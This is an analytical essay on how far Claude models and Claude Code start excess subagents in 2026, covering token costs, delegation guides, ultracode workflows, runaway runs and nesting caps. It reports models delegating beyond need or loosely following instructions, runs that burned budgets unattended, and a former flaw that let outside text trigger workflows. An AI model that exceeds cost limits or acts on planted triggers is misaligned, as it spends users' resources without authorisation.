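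The percentage also depends on the sample. If some runs used a hundred times as many tokens as others, while the models were all fairly similar, token use would explain most of the variance and the choice of model very little. A sample with similar token budgets and very different models could reverse this. Anthropic does not report the number of runs, the models tested or the range of token use.

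ArthurChiao's translation adds that the other two factors, the number of tool calls and the choice of model, account for only 15%. The subtraction is correct but may understate their importance. Every tool call adds tokens to the history, so token use and the number of calls rise together, and the 80% attributed to token use includes any effect they share. The choice of model can also matter a great deal. Anthropic found that moving to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

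The most important fact about BrowseComp for overspawning is that all its questions are hard. Suppose each search has an independent chance q of finding the answer, so that n searches find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a hard question with q = 0.02, ten searches succeed 18% of the time and fifty succeed 64% of the time. A study of only such questions would find that success rises with compute use. For an easy question with q = 0.9, one search succeeds 90% of the time and two succeed 99% of the time. After ten searches, the chance that the answer is still missing is one in ten billion, so forty more would make no noticeable difference. If the source does not exist, q is zero and no number of searches will find it.

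Real searches are not independent, because agents learn from earlier results. The pattern still holds, since success cannot rise above 100% and easy questions get close to it almost immediately. The 80% figure therefore does not justify using many tokens on simple queries, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. Readers of the press coverage could easily have concluded otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reported that token use explained about 80% of performance differences "in internal testing", without naming BrowseComp or mentioning that its questions are hard.

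### Four times and fifteen times a chat

In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many. Users presumably give a research system bigger questions, so the 3.75-fold difference between agents and multi-agent systems may not come entirely from using more agents.

The fifteenfold figure compares the tokens used for a research report with those used for a chat. It doesn't measure waste, because a report that draws on dozens of sources needs more reading than a chat reply does. It also doesn't show how much more the report costs. The post doesn't break the tokens down into input, output and cached input, and Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, would process many of the tokens in a system like the one Anthropic evaluated.

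The figure is more useful as a warning about routing. If a chat can answer a question in 2,000 tokens and a multi-agent system uses fifteen times as many, a user who chooses the multi-agent system pays for 28,000 extra tokens and gets roughly the same answer. A lead agent that works properly would use far fewer tokens than average on such a question, but it would still have to start a subagent and read its report.

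Anthropic concludes in the post that multi-agent systems make economic sense only when the task is valuable enough to pay for the better performance. It recommends them for independent pieces of work rather than dependent steps, as it does in its advice for Claude Code. It considers most coding tasks a poor fit because they have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and because models at the time were not good at coordinating with other agents in real time.

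## How readily successive Claude models delegate, 2026

Anthropic tuned the prompts of its 2025 Research system to one generation of models, and later models have differed considerably in how readily they delegate. The company publishes prompting advice for each major model, and much of the 2026 advice includes a passage on subagents. These passages are the closest thing to a public record of how readily one developer's successive models delegate.

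For Claude Opus 4.6, the passage is in a general guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. For Opus 4.7 it is in a blog post, *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). Later models have guides of their own, including *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. (Fable is a more expensive line of models than Opus.)

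| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's wording | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | "has a strong tendency to use subagents" | State when subagents are warranted and when they aren't |
| Opus 4.7 | April | "spawns fewer subagents by default" | Spell out when to use several at once |
| Opus 4.8 | May | "tends to spawn fewer subagents by default" | The same |
| Fable 5 | June | "dispatches parallel subagents more readily than prior models" | Use subagents frequently |
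| Opus 5 | July | "delegates to subagents more readily than prior models" | Restrict delegation by prompt or by a cap |
| Fable 5.1 | September | No comparison with earlier models | Let the lead agent work while subagents run |
| Fable 5.2 | After Fable 5.1 | "subagent delegation", in a list of differences from earlier models | None in the general guide |

The dates in this section are those of the models, and some of the wording may be newer because Anthropic keeps revising its guides. The guide for Opus 4.8, for example, already refers readers to instructions for moving to Opus 5.5. Only the post on Opus 4.7 has its own date, 16 April.

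### What the wording establishes

The most specific statement is Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 might start subagents to explore code when a direct grep call, a plain text search through the files, "is faster and sufficient". By Anthropic's own judgement, then, the subagents in such cases are unnecessary, which makes this overspawning.

A small test by Ishikawa (2026) gives an idea of what an unnecessary agent can cost. In *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates*, Ishikawa had Claude Code start Opus 5 and reply with only "OK". The four-token answer required about 36,000 tokens of input. It cost 21.5 cents the first time, when the provider had to write more than half of that input to the cache, and 1.8 cents when Ishikawa repeated the test with all the input cached. A subagent's starting prompt may be much shorter, but the model still has to process it before the first search. An orchestrator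 in mid-conversation, by contrast, already has most of its prompt in the cache and can run grep for little more than the price of one cached turn.

The remaining statements only rank the models, and incompletely. Suppose Opus 4.6 started an average of ten subagents on a set of tasks, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 started three. If "prior models" means only the most recent Opus, an average of four for Opus 5 would fit Anthropic's wording as well as forty would. The wording also doesn't establish whether Opus 4.8 delegates less than Opus 4.7 or about as much. Anthropic describes the two models in nearly the same words and gives nearly the same sample prompt for both, so it may have reused the passage.

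A greater readiness to delegate isn't necessarily a fault. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Opus 5 in almost identical terms, yet it recommends frequent subagents for Fable 5 and restraint for Opus 5. One possible reason is the size of the tasks. Anthropic advises teams to give Fable 5 their hardest unsolved problems, which are more likely to contain several large, separate pieces of work. In the Opus 5 guide, Anthropic objects to delegation on small tasks because it "multiplies cost and time".

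Anthropic presumably has data on this behaviour, since it tells readers to treat any technique that names a model "as measured on that model". But its guides for these models give only qualitative advice, without the average number of subagents per task or the share of tasks on which a model delegates. I would trust the guides on the direction of the changes from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and from Opus 4.8 to 5, because Anthropic can observe its models across many users and has little commercial reason to invent a complaint about its own product. I would not draw any conclusion from them about the size of those changes.

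Old prompts may also have caused Opus 4.6 to create some of its subagents. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than their predecessors, so wording that developers wrote for models that used tools too little, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", can now cause overuse. The 2025 Research prompt contains similar wording in its capitalised order to create subagents in parallel.

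### Prompts, effort settings and caps

Anthropic's first remedy is to tell the model when to delegate. Its general sample prompt, much like its advice to Claude Code users, assigns independent work to subagents and keeps small or sequential jobs with the main model. The stricter sample prompt for Opus 5 limits delegation to large, independent tasks and rules it out for anything the model can finish in "a handful of tool calls". It also limits the model to one subagent when one can do the job.

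Like the rules in the Research prompts, these rules still depend on the model's judgement of the task. They probably help because a few tool calls is a more definite standard than "when useful". Anthropic publishes no figures on how much they reduce delegation.

Delegation instructions also need changing when the model changes. Under the sample prompt for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the model must not use subagents for work it can complete in a single response, but should start several at once when it has multiple files to read. The second instruction compensates for models that delegate little. If a developer keeps it for Opus 5, which already delegates readily, the model may use three subagents to read three short files.

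Old instructions also add agents for verification. Anthropic advises developers to delete lines such as "use a subagent to verify" from prompts for Opus 5, because the model checks its work anyway. According to the guide, removing such lines "reduces wasted tokens with no loss in quality". This is the closest thing in the guides to a proper test for overspawning, because it compares token use at equal quality. However, Anthropic gives no numbers, and the finding covers verification instructions in general, not just those that call for subagents.

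For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends the opposite on long tasks, because separate verifier subagents with fresh context tend to do better than self-critique. A single prompt for both models would be wrong for one of them. Anthropic's advice on Opus 5 is also not entirely consistent. On the day of the model's release, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommended verifier agents to check work against a user's taste, in interface design for example. A model may well need a second opinion on taste more than on whether its code runs.

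Lowering the effort setting is a less targeted remedy. Anthropic suggests it as a fallback when Opus 4.6 remains too aggressive after changes to the prompt, and as the main control on token cost for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 uses tools substantially more in coding and search at high and xhigh effort. Since a model starts a subagent by calling a tool, lower effort plausibly means fewer subagents, but the guides don't report that effect separately. Lower effort also reduces thinking, which can hurt performance on hard tasks that don't need subagents.

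Changes in default effort make the models harder to compare. Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at xhigh by default, and Anthropic moved existing users to that level unless they had already chosen one. Opus 4.8 defaults to high, though on coding tasks this uses about as many tokens as Opus 4.7's default did, according to The Context's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic cautions in its Fable 5.1 guide that the same level name doesn't mean the same amount of thinking on different models. If a user noticed more subagents after an upgrade, the cause could be the new model, the new default effort or both.

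For Opus 5, Anthropic also points developers to hard limits on delegation depth, the number of subagents running at once, and spending in dollars. Claude Code gained the configurable depth and concurrency limits on 21 July, three days before Opus 5 came out, according to the release list in Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*. Only the spending limit restricts the total number of subagents, because a concurrency cap of two still permits forty subagents running two at a time.

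### The Claude Code instruction for Opus 5

Anthropic also changed Claude Code's instructions to the model about delegation. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a third-party summary of the version released on 19 July, describes an instruction not to start agents unless the user asks for them or names a type of agent. A request for a "thorough" answer or for "multiple angles" was no longer enough reason to start several. Anthropic presumably chose these phrases because they had been triggering unwanted subagents. The prompts also described a drawback of delegation: each subagent starts without context and has to work out again what the orchestrator already knows.

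Opus 5 and Claude Code 2.1.219 followed on 24 July. A community bug report from that day, issue 80988, claimed that this version added an instruction for Opus 5 not to call the Agent tool unless the user asked for it. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, describes the report as a user's diagnosis rather than an official statement and notes that the issue was still open on 31 July. Mercer, who writes for a company that sells tools for agents, mentions no reply from Anthropic.

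Anthropic confirms part of the claim in its Opus 5 guide, where it writes that Claude Code adds "a delegation instruction of its own" on this model, but it does not quote the instruction. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.219* (2026) describes milder guidance for that version, to avoid using several subagents for one small job and to reserve parallel work for independent, sizeable tasks. There is therefore good evidence that Claude Code has a special instruction for Opus 5, but the exact wording comes from the bug report. The timing is also uncertain, because Tech Dev Notes places the "unless you ask" rule in a version released before Claude Code supported Opus 5.

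The instruction is part of Claude Code, not the model. Enterprise DNA's *A Reddit user found a hardcoded instruction…* blurs this distinction by describing a discovery inside the "Opus 5 model". According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code adds the instruction only with its standard system prompt. Developers who replace or omit that prompt have to supply a delegation instruction themselves.

For some users, the result was too little delegation. Claude Code lets people define specialised subagents, such as a code reviewer, each with a description of when the orchestrator should use it. A description like "Use proactively after implementation" is meant to trigger the subagent without a further request. If the model may delegate only when the user asks, it can reasonably ignore that description and review the code itself, or skip the separate review.

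Mercer's workarounds turn the user's general preference into an explicit request. The user can name the subagent in the prompt or select it with an @-mention, which guarantees that it runs, according to Anthropic's documentation. For a standing request, Mercer suggests writing "I am requesting the Agent tool for these cases" in the project's instructions, followed by a list of cases and a limit of two subagents. A script can also add such a request to every prompt, which uses some extra tokens each time.

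It is hard to tell how many people had this problem. The public evidence includes a bug report, a Reddit post and a Hacker News thread that, according to Enterprise DNA, received 24 points. Neither Mercer nor Enterprise DNA compares how often Claude Code delegated before and after the change.

The complaints are consistent with Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 delegates more readily. Anthropic (2026) required version 2.1.219 or later for Opus 5 in Claude Code, so users there generally got the new model and the new instruction at the same time. Their logs could show few subagents even if the model tends strongly to delegate, because the instruction could be suppressing that tendency. Measuring the model's own tendency would require running it without the instruction.

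The instruction also stands out because Anthropic was otherwise removing rules. In its post on context engineering, Anthropic reported cutting over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and letting them use their judgement instead, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It doesn't explain why delegation still needed an instruction. The model's judgement may have been worse on delegation than on matters like code comments, or the harm may have been mainly higher costs, which an evaluation of code quality would not detect.

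If a rule lets the model delegate only when the user asks, the model has to check whether the user authorised delegation instead of judging whether the task would benefit from it. This is much easier, and it protects users from surprise costs. But the model misses useful delegation whenever users don't know to ask for it.

Anthropic also allowed more delegation in some ways. Ishikawa reports that version 2.1.219 raised the default delegation depth from one level to three. It also set a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents for dynamic workflows, a feature for running larger groups of agents, but the guideline is advisory and users can raise or remove it. Anthropic kept adjusting delegation through the summer, and Tech Dev Notes lists "tighter subagent-spawning discipline" again for a version released on 31 August.

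### What subagents added on BrowseComp

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 did 2.8% better on BrowseComp, the test of hard web searches, when it could start subagents than in the best single-agent runs. This almost certainly means percentage points, because in the model's system card the single agent failed on 16.3% of the questions and the multi-agent system on 13.4%. Subagents therefore eliminated about a sixth of the failures.

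The post doesn't give the token use of either set-up. If subagents doubled it, the multi-agent system would answer about 28 more questions correctly out of 1,000, using as many extra tokens as 1,000 single-agent attempts. That is about 35 attempts' worth of tokens for each additional correct answer, which could be worthwhile for an investor checking a company before buying it, but probably not for someone checking a detail about a film.

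Anthropic achieved a larger gain without subagents by letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output, so that only the relevant parts entered its context window. Its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, eliminating about 30% of the failures. This gain is not directly comparable to the one from subagents because the starting accuracy was much lower, but filtering has the advantage of reducing how much text the model processes.

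Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 tends to delegate code exploration that a text search could handle, and a gain on hard web searches is also little evidence about that habit. According to the guides, Fable 5.1 completes coding tasks faster on average when the lead agent keeps working while its subagents run, with similar quality, token use and cost. Both arrangements use subagents, so the comparison doesn't show whether the task needed any.

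### Delegating to save money

Some users ask for more subagents to save money. Willison (2026) did so on 3 July, a few days before an expected price rise for Fable. He told Claude Code to use its judgement to choose "an appropriate lower power model" for every coding task and to run that model in a subagent. Claude saved this as a standing instruction, with Sonnet for substantial coding, the smaller Haiku for trivial edits, and the main model for design and review. Willison reported that he was getting a lot done and that his Fable allowance was shrinking more slowly.

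This is one user's early impression, without a comparison run, but the arithmetic supports it. Let S be the tokens that the main model would use to do the job itself, W the tokens that the workers use, and O the extra tokens that the main model uses to instruct them and review their work. If a worker's tokens cost r times as much as the main model's, delegation saves money when

O + rW < S.

Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, so r is 0.5 when Fable delegates to Opus. If S is 100,000 and O is 10,000, the workers can use up to 180,000 tokens before delegation becomes more expensive. If the workers run on the same model as the orchestrator, the limit is 90,000. The formula assumes the same mix of input, output and cached tokens throughout. Willison's workers could therefore have used more tokens in total and still saved him money, and the number of subagents he used doesn't measure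 waste.

Switching the main conversation to a cheaper model mid-session means paying to process the whole history again, because each model has its own cache. Anthropic therefore advises developers who need a cheaper model to use a subagent instead.

The saving disappears if the workers don't run on a cheaper model. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, which searches code without changing it, used to run on Haiku. Since version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, it has used the main conversation's model by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When the main model is Fable, Explore runs on Opus for subscribers but stays on Fable for customers on some cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock. An Opus user who doesn't override this default now pays Opus prices for an unnecessary code search, a kind of delegation that Anthropic warns about in Opus 4.6.

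Even an explicit choice of model may not take effect. In a bug report titled *Opus spawns only Opus subagents, despite different instructions*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes choosing GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5 for subagents and seeing every one labelled Opus 4.6. The user saw this only when Opus was the orchestrator. The label could have been wrong, so anyone who delegates to save money can check the bill to see which model each subagent used.

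## Claude Code runs that started dozens or hundreds of agents, 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (28 May 2026) announces a feature for large jobs, in which scripts run "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents" in a single session. It warns that these scripts can use substantially more tokens than ordinary work. Anthropic released the feature in the same months that it was asking its models to delegate less on small jobs. The announcement's main example is a rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. Anthropic doesn't give the cost, but hundreds of agents is not obviously excessive for a job of that size.

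Three user reports describe large or wasteful runs that are harder to justify. An older story about 23 subagents and a $47,000 bill has spread more widely than any of these reports, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Who decides the number of agents

In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a short JavaScript script for the task that launches subagents, instead of launching them itself turn by turn. A part of the harness called the runtime executes the script in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a small example that looks for missing login checks in a web application. One agent lists the files in a folder, and the script then starts another agent for each file. The findings stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context window.

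That script starts one agent to find files and another for each file found, so Claude never chooses the total. A folder of twelve files leads to 13 agents, and a folder of three hundred leads to 301. If the script also has a separate agent try to refute each finding, the total rises by one per finding. The orchestrator does not have to re-read hundreds of reports, but it also has no chance to notice that the first ten agents have already settled the question, unless Claude wrote a check for this into the script.

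Some patterns that Anthropic recommends need a great many agents. In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), two Claude Code developers suggest sorting a thousand or more support tickets with a separate agent for each comparison between two tickets. A knockout tournament among 1,000 tickets takes 999 agents and identifies only the most severe ticket, and a full ranking by pairwise comparison takes more than 8,500. They also suggest sorting the tickets into rough groups, which takes far less compute. Another sample prompt, about a test that fails about once in fifty runs, ends "don't stop until one theory survives the evidence," which sets no endpoint if no theory survives. The developers also advise users to ask whether a task really needs more compute, since most coding tasks don't need five reviewers.

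Each agent runs on the session's model, however expensive, unless the script or the user's settings assign another.

A user can start a workflow by asking for one or by typing the keyword "ultracode" in a prompt. Ultracode can also be turned on for a whole session. Claude then plans a workflow for every substantive task without being asked, and a single request can lead to several workflows in a row: one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change.

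### Limits, warnings and what ultracode turns off

| Control | Threshold | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once in a workflow | 16 by default | Enforced, but users can choose any number from 1 to 256 |
| Agents in one run | 1,000 | Enforced |
| Size guideline | Fewer than 10 agents by default, fewer than 5 on the Pro plan | Advice to Claude, which the user's prompt can override |
| "Large workflow" warning | More than 25 agents, or a projected 1.5 million tokens | A notice to the user; the run continues |

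Anthropic describes the cap of 1,000 agents as a protection against runaway loops, but it only loosely limits compute use because it doesn't restrict how many tokens each agent uses. In *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, Balic measured a run of 98 agents that used 2.36 million tokens, or about 24,000 each. At that rate, 1,000 agents would use about 24 million tokens, and agents with long jobs would use far more.

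Ultracode turns off several of Claude Code's milder protections, including the "Large workflow" warning and the limit on how many ordinary subagents run at once. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agents' actions in place of the user, Claude Code also doesn't ask the user to approve the first workflow. At launch, Anthropic recommended auto mode for workflows and presented ultracode as one of two ways to start them. Under the current rules, a user who follows both suggestions could start a hundred agents without seeing a confirmation or a warning.

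Anthropic's reason is that users who turn on ultracode have already opted in to large runs. This is a fair argument that users authorised the runs, but a weaker one that they expected them, because turning on the mode doesn't tell them how large any particular run will be.

Several of these controls arrived after the launch. The keyword was originally "workflow", which programmers use for many other things, and it changed to "ultracode" at the start of June (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates*). Until version 2.1.210, the keyword also worked in text that reached the session from outside, such as a comment on a proposed code change, so someone other than the user could start a workflow. Version 2.1.202 added the size setting in July (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.202*). Its default was "unrestricted" until version 2.1.219, for which Ishikawa reported the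 guideline of fewer than 15 agents. Anthropic's documentation now gives fewer than 10.

### Seventy agents for a "deep search"

AI Productivity's *Claude Code Spun Up 70 Agents Autonomously in Ultracode Mode* summarises a user's post about asking for a "deep search" with ultracode on. Claude Code organised the work into four phases and started roughly 70 agents, though the user hadn't specified either number. The article doesn't give the subject of the search, the number of tokens used or the answer, and it reports no comment from Anthropic.

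This run was close to what Anthropic advertised. The user had turned on a setting that plans workflows automatically and then asked for depth, so the run was authorised. The "autonomously" in the headline describes the setting working normally. The user may still have been surprised, because nothing in the request suggested as many as 70 agents.

Whether the 70-agent run was overspawning depends on what ten agents would have found, and nobody appears to have tried that. The best available standard is Anthropic's later guideline. Seventy agents is more than seven times the present default and exceeds even the "large" setting, which aims for fewer than 50, so by that standard the run was very big for an unspecified search. But the guideline allows for tasks that need a different scale, and a search through thousands of files might be one.

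### 199 agents and no answer

Another user reported that a "deep research" command started about 199 agents and used up the session's allowance before giving an answer. Claude Code has a built-in workflow of that name, which follows a script from Anthropic and runs only when the user invokes it, so ultracode need not have been on. If the user ran this workflow, the number of agents depended more on Anthropic's script than on Claude's judgement about the question.

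Balic had Claude Code reconstruct the script from version 2.1.170 and describes five phases:

1. One agent splits the question into five angles.
2. Five agents search the web, one for each angle.
3. Further agents read up to 15 of the sources found, and extract two to five checkable claims from each.
4. Three agents try to refute each claim selected for checking, and the claim is dropped if two of them succeed.
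5. One agent writes the report from the claims that survive.

Balic's own test question was whether a low-compute method of adapting language models works as well as full retraining. The run took about thirteen minutes and used 98 agents: one to plan, five to search, 16 to read, 75 to verify and one to write. Its 2.36 million tokens would cost between $12 and $59 at list prices for Opus 4.8, before any caching discount. The exact figure depends on how many tokens were input and how many were output, which Balic didn't log.

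A run could start about 199 agents without malfunctioning. The reading agents in Balic's run extracted 77 claims, but the script verified only 25 of them. A version that verified every claim would start 1 + 5 + 15 + (59 × 3) + 1 = 199 agents if it had 15 sources and 59 claims. This explanation is conjecture, and a second workflow or a batch of restarted agents could produce the same total.

The script starts three agents to verify each claim, but two matching votes decide whether the claim is kept, so the third agent is unnecessary whenever the first two agree. If they had always agreed in Balic's run, 25 of the 98 agents could have been left out without changing the report. Starting all three together saves time, which may matter more to some users than the extra tokens. Balic also objects that three copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so their votes are not independent.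 In that run, 75 verifiers eliminated four claims.

The user with 199 agents paid for a report and didn't get one, so the run wasn't worth the money, however many agents it should have used. This outcome is likely when a run starts with little allowance left, because the last agent writes the whole report. If the run stops after 95% of the work, the user has only saved fragments. Since version 2.1.271, an interactive run that reaches a subscription limit usually waits for the limit to reset and then continues. In earlier versions, agents that hit the limit failed, although Claude Code could reuse some of the completed results if the user relaunched the run.

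Using up an allowance is also weaker evidence of overspawning when the allowance is small. *Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (2026), a blog post about Claude's website, complains that its author could ask at most one research question every six hours or so. A small spreadsheet job had also used up a whole session's allowance and failed before finishing, and the post doesn't mention multiple agents in that job. The post proposes that such features should refuse a task that would exceed the budget or scale it back to fit. Either would have helped the user with 199 agents more than a cap of 1,000 agents did.

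### 1.7 million tokens and no output

AI Productivity's *Claude's UltraCode Burned 1.7M Tokens With No Output* describes a user who tried ultracode soon after its release. Seven agents finished their work, but another got stuck in a loop of failures. The main agent proposed keeping the seven finished results and rerunning only the stuck agent. That didn't work, and the user lost 1.7 million tokens within minutes and got no output. AI Productivity doesn't describe the task. It reports that Anthropic doesn't refund token use, but it doesn't report any response from the company to this case.

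Eight agents is a modest number, and nothing suggests that the task needed fewer. They used about 210,000 tokens each on average, nearly nine times as many as the agents in Balic's run. The fault was therefore runaway compute use rather than the number of agents, and a failed recovery made it worse. The user had authorised a workflow but not a loop, and the tokens were wasted because the run returned nothing.

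Under Anthropic's current rules for relaunching a workflow, the recovery could have repeated finished work. Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses the saved results of finished agents until it reaches one that failed. It then reruns that agent and every later one, including those that had finished. The plan would have worked if the stuck agent was the last of the eight to start, but if it was the first, all seven finished agents would have run again. Rewriting the stuck agent's instructions also causes the agents after it to rerun. Anthropic has disclosed that, before version 2.1.305, finished agents could run again even when the user relaunched certain scripts unchanged.

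AI Productivity's account is unclear about which of these happened. It states that the fix never ran, and also that Claude reported the cache failure after the tokens had been used. The 1.7 million tokens could therefore cover one attempt or two.

The existing safeguards would not have caught this loop. The run had only eight agents, too few to reach the cap on agents. Claude Code restarts an agent up to five times if its output stops arriving, but not if it keeps producing useless output. The run used enough tokens to trigger the "Large workflow" warning, but ultracode suppresses that warning. AI Productivity complains that ultracode has no built-in spending cap. Anthropic's developers had written on 2 June that users can set a token budget for a workflow in the prompt, but a newcomer has to know that and guess a suitable figure.

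The cost was probably small. At the Opus 4.8 prices Balic gives, 1.7 million tokens cost between $8.50 and $42.50 without caching.

### Twenty-three subagents and $47,000

Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* tells a story involving a far larger sum, set two months before dynamic workflows existed. In this version, an engineering team at a financial-services firm logged in on the morning of 1 April 2026 to find a $47,000 bill for the previous 72 hours. Twenty-three Claude Code subagents, started for a large rewrite of the firm's code, had run unattended over the weekend. Other versions disagree about the user and the project. Septim Labs names no firm or engineer, shows no invoice or log, and uses the story to promote a $29 tool that halts subagents when they exceed a budget.

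The article's details are inconsistent. April 1 was a Wednesday, so the previous 72 hours began on Sunday morning and covered mostly working days. The article then labels its timeline "April 1-3", after the bill had supposedly arrived, and later blames the same loss on a six-hour delay. It also says "Claude 4.7 Sonnet" is good at parallel tool calls. Opus 4.7 did not come out until mid-April, and Anthropic was recommending Sonnet 4.6 during the same wave of complaints, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*.

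The amount is possible, though that doesn't show that anyone spent it. At $5 per million input tokens, $47,000 buys 9.4 billion tokens, or about 410 million for each subagent. An agent that re-read a 500,000-token context at full price every five minutes would use that many in 72 hours.

For support, Septim Labs cites issue #41930 on Claude Code's GitHub page, which it calls the root discussion, with more than 200 comments from developers "with similar stories". According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Finally Explains Why Claude Code Has Been Burning Through Quotas*, the issue's title refers to "abnormal usage limit drain across all paid tiers since March 23", a date nine days before the alleged bill. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug [Update]* (2026) covered the same complaints on 26 March, including one from a subscriber whose usage went from 21% to 100%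 on a single prompt.

The issue as a whole shows users running out of a subscription allowance. That is a real grievance for someone paying $200 a month, but reaching the limit of a fixed-price plan normally stops the work and does not by itself create a five-figure bill. One of the comments might mention such a bill.

Anthropic employee Lydia Hallie, quoted by The Decoder, blamed the problem on tighter limits at peak hours and very long conversations, and said that the bugs Anthropic had fixed had not caused incorrect billing. According to VibeCodeHQ, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, gave two main causes on 13 April. The first was that users who returned to a long conversation after more than an hour paid to process all of it again, at about 12.5 times the cached rate. The second was that a "surprisingly large number of users" were running many agents or background automations through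 plugins without realising what they cost. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming its users' habits, and VibeCodeHQ also mentions an outside analysis that found 11 bugs. Claude Code's usage page now shows the approximate share of recent use that came from subagents, so users can check part of this themselves.

Subagents therefore contributed to the real complaints, which helps explain why the $47,000 story was easy to believe. A precise sum is also easier to remember than a percentage of an allowance, and an issue number with hundreds of comments looks like a source to anyone who doesn't open it. Readers can verify that the issue concerns usage limits, that the complaints began before April and that Anthropic answered them, but the only source for the team, the bill and the 23 subagents is a company that was selling a remedy.

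*Switching to Fable 5* (Ritter, 2026) gives a much better account of a large bill. Ritter's company, CopilotKit, changed models on a Tuesday morning and owed Anthropic roughly $22,000 by Wednesday morning, after five engineers had done what he describes as normal work. CopilotKit sells tools for AI agents, and Ritter uses the episode to recommend its internal methods, but he puts his name to the account and offers a cause that other users can test. CopilotKit tentatively attributes the bill to Fable 5 following a written instruction to keep subagents small much less literally than older models had, and carrying about a megabyte of context. The company noticed the problem within twelve hours because it was already recording the number of turns and subagents and the size of each turn.

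## Nested subagents, stuck loops and hard limits

When one orchestrator or script starts every subagent in a run, the reason for the total is usually in its log or code. But if subagents can start other subagents, each decides only how many it will start itself, so no single agent or script decides the total.

### How a tree of agents grows

Suppose every agent starts b subagents, down to a delegation depth of d. There is one orchestrator, with b agents on the level below it, b² on the next level, and b^d on the last. Adding these up gives

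total agents = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

If b is 1, the formula would divide by zero, but the total is simply d + 1.

| Fan-out at every level | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 364 |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 |

Most of the agents are on the last level. With a fan-out of five and a depth of five, 3,125 of the 3,906 agents are there, so removing that level cuts the total to about a fifth.

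Suppose each agent reads 70,000 tokens, as each of the four workers did in the earlier example of a divided job. The tree of 63 agents then reads 4.4 million tokens, and the tree of 3,906 reads 273 million. Both trees fit within a cap of five levels. The cap guarantees that delegation ends, because agents on the last level can't delegate. But it doesn't limit total token use, because it doesn't limit the fan-out or the tokens each agent uses.

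Real trees are less regular because many subagents don't delegate. The formula still gives the expected total if b is the average number of subagents per agent. As with the task queue in BabyAGI, growth depends on whether that average is above or below 1.

A fan-out of 1 can be wasteful too. If each agent hands its whole task to a single subagent, a chain that reaches depth five involves six agents, and only the last does any work. Anthropic announced on 7 July 2026 that agents in Claude Code had become less likely to re-delegate their entire task, so this had apparently been happening there.

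### Claude Code's rules on nesting

Until June 2026, only the main agent in Claude Code could start subagents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a guide from a company that sells add-ons for the program, quotes the reason from Anthropic's documentation at the time: "This prevents infinite nesting." The ban ended on 10 June, when Anthropic's *v2.1.172* introduced nesting up to five levels deep.

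Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, described nesting as a way to manage context better. In an example from Claude Fast, a subagent investigating one possible cause of a slow checkout page needs to compare server logs with the code. It can have a nested subagent search the logs and report one line, which keeps the raw logs out of the first subagent's context window.

Cherny called the five-level cap a starting point. Anthropic said it was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", but a depth cap is poorly suited to that. If each agent started three subagents, 243 could be running on the fifth level alone. Claude Fast reported that users often had to tell Claude explicitly to delegate downwards, so such trees were probably rare.

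Anthropic changed the rules several more times that summer.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Allowed nesting to five levels |
| 17 July | Limited each session to 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July | Limited concurrent subagents to 20 and turned nesting off by default |
| 24 July | Allowed nesting to three levels by default |
| 7 August | Removed the limit of 200 |

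Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, warned users with several levels of subagents that the 21 July version would break their set-ups unless they changed a setting. Nesting was back three days later. Anthropic explained why it introduced the caps but not how many incidents led to them, so the changes are better evidence of its developers' concern about runaway subagent trees than of how often users encountered them.

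The default nesting limit for subagents is still three levels below the main conversation, according to Anthropic, and users can change it. A subagent on the last level doesn't receive the Agent tool, so it has to do its work itself. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to delegate at the limit. Withholding the tool is better because it prevents the model from wasting turns on calls that are bound to fail.

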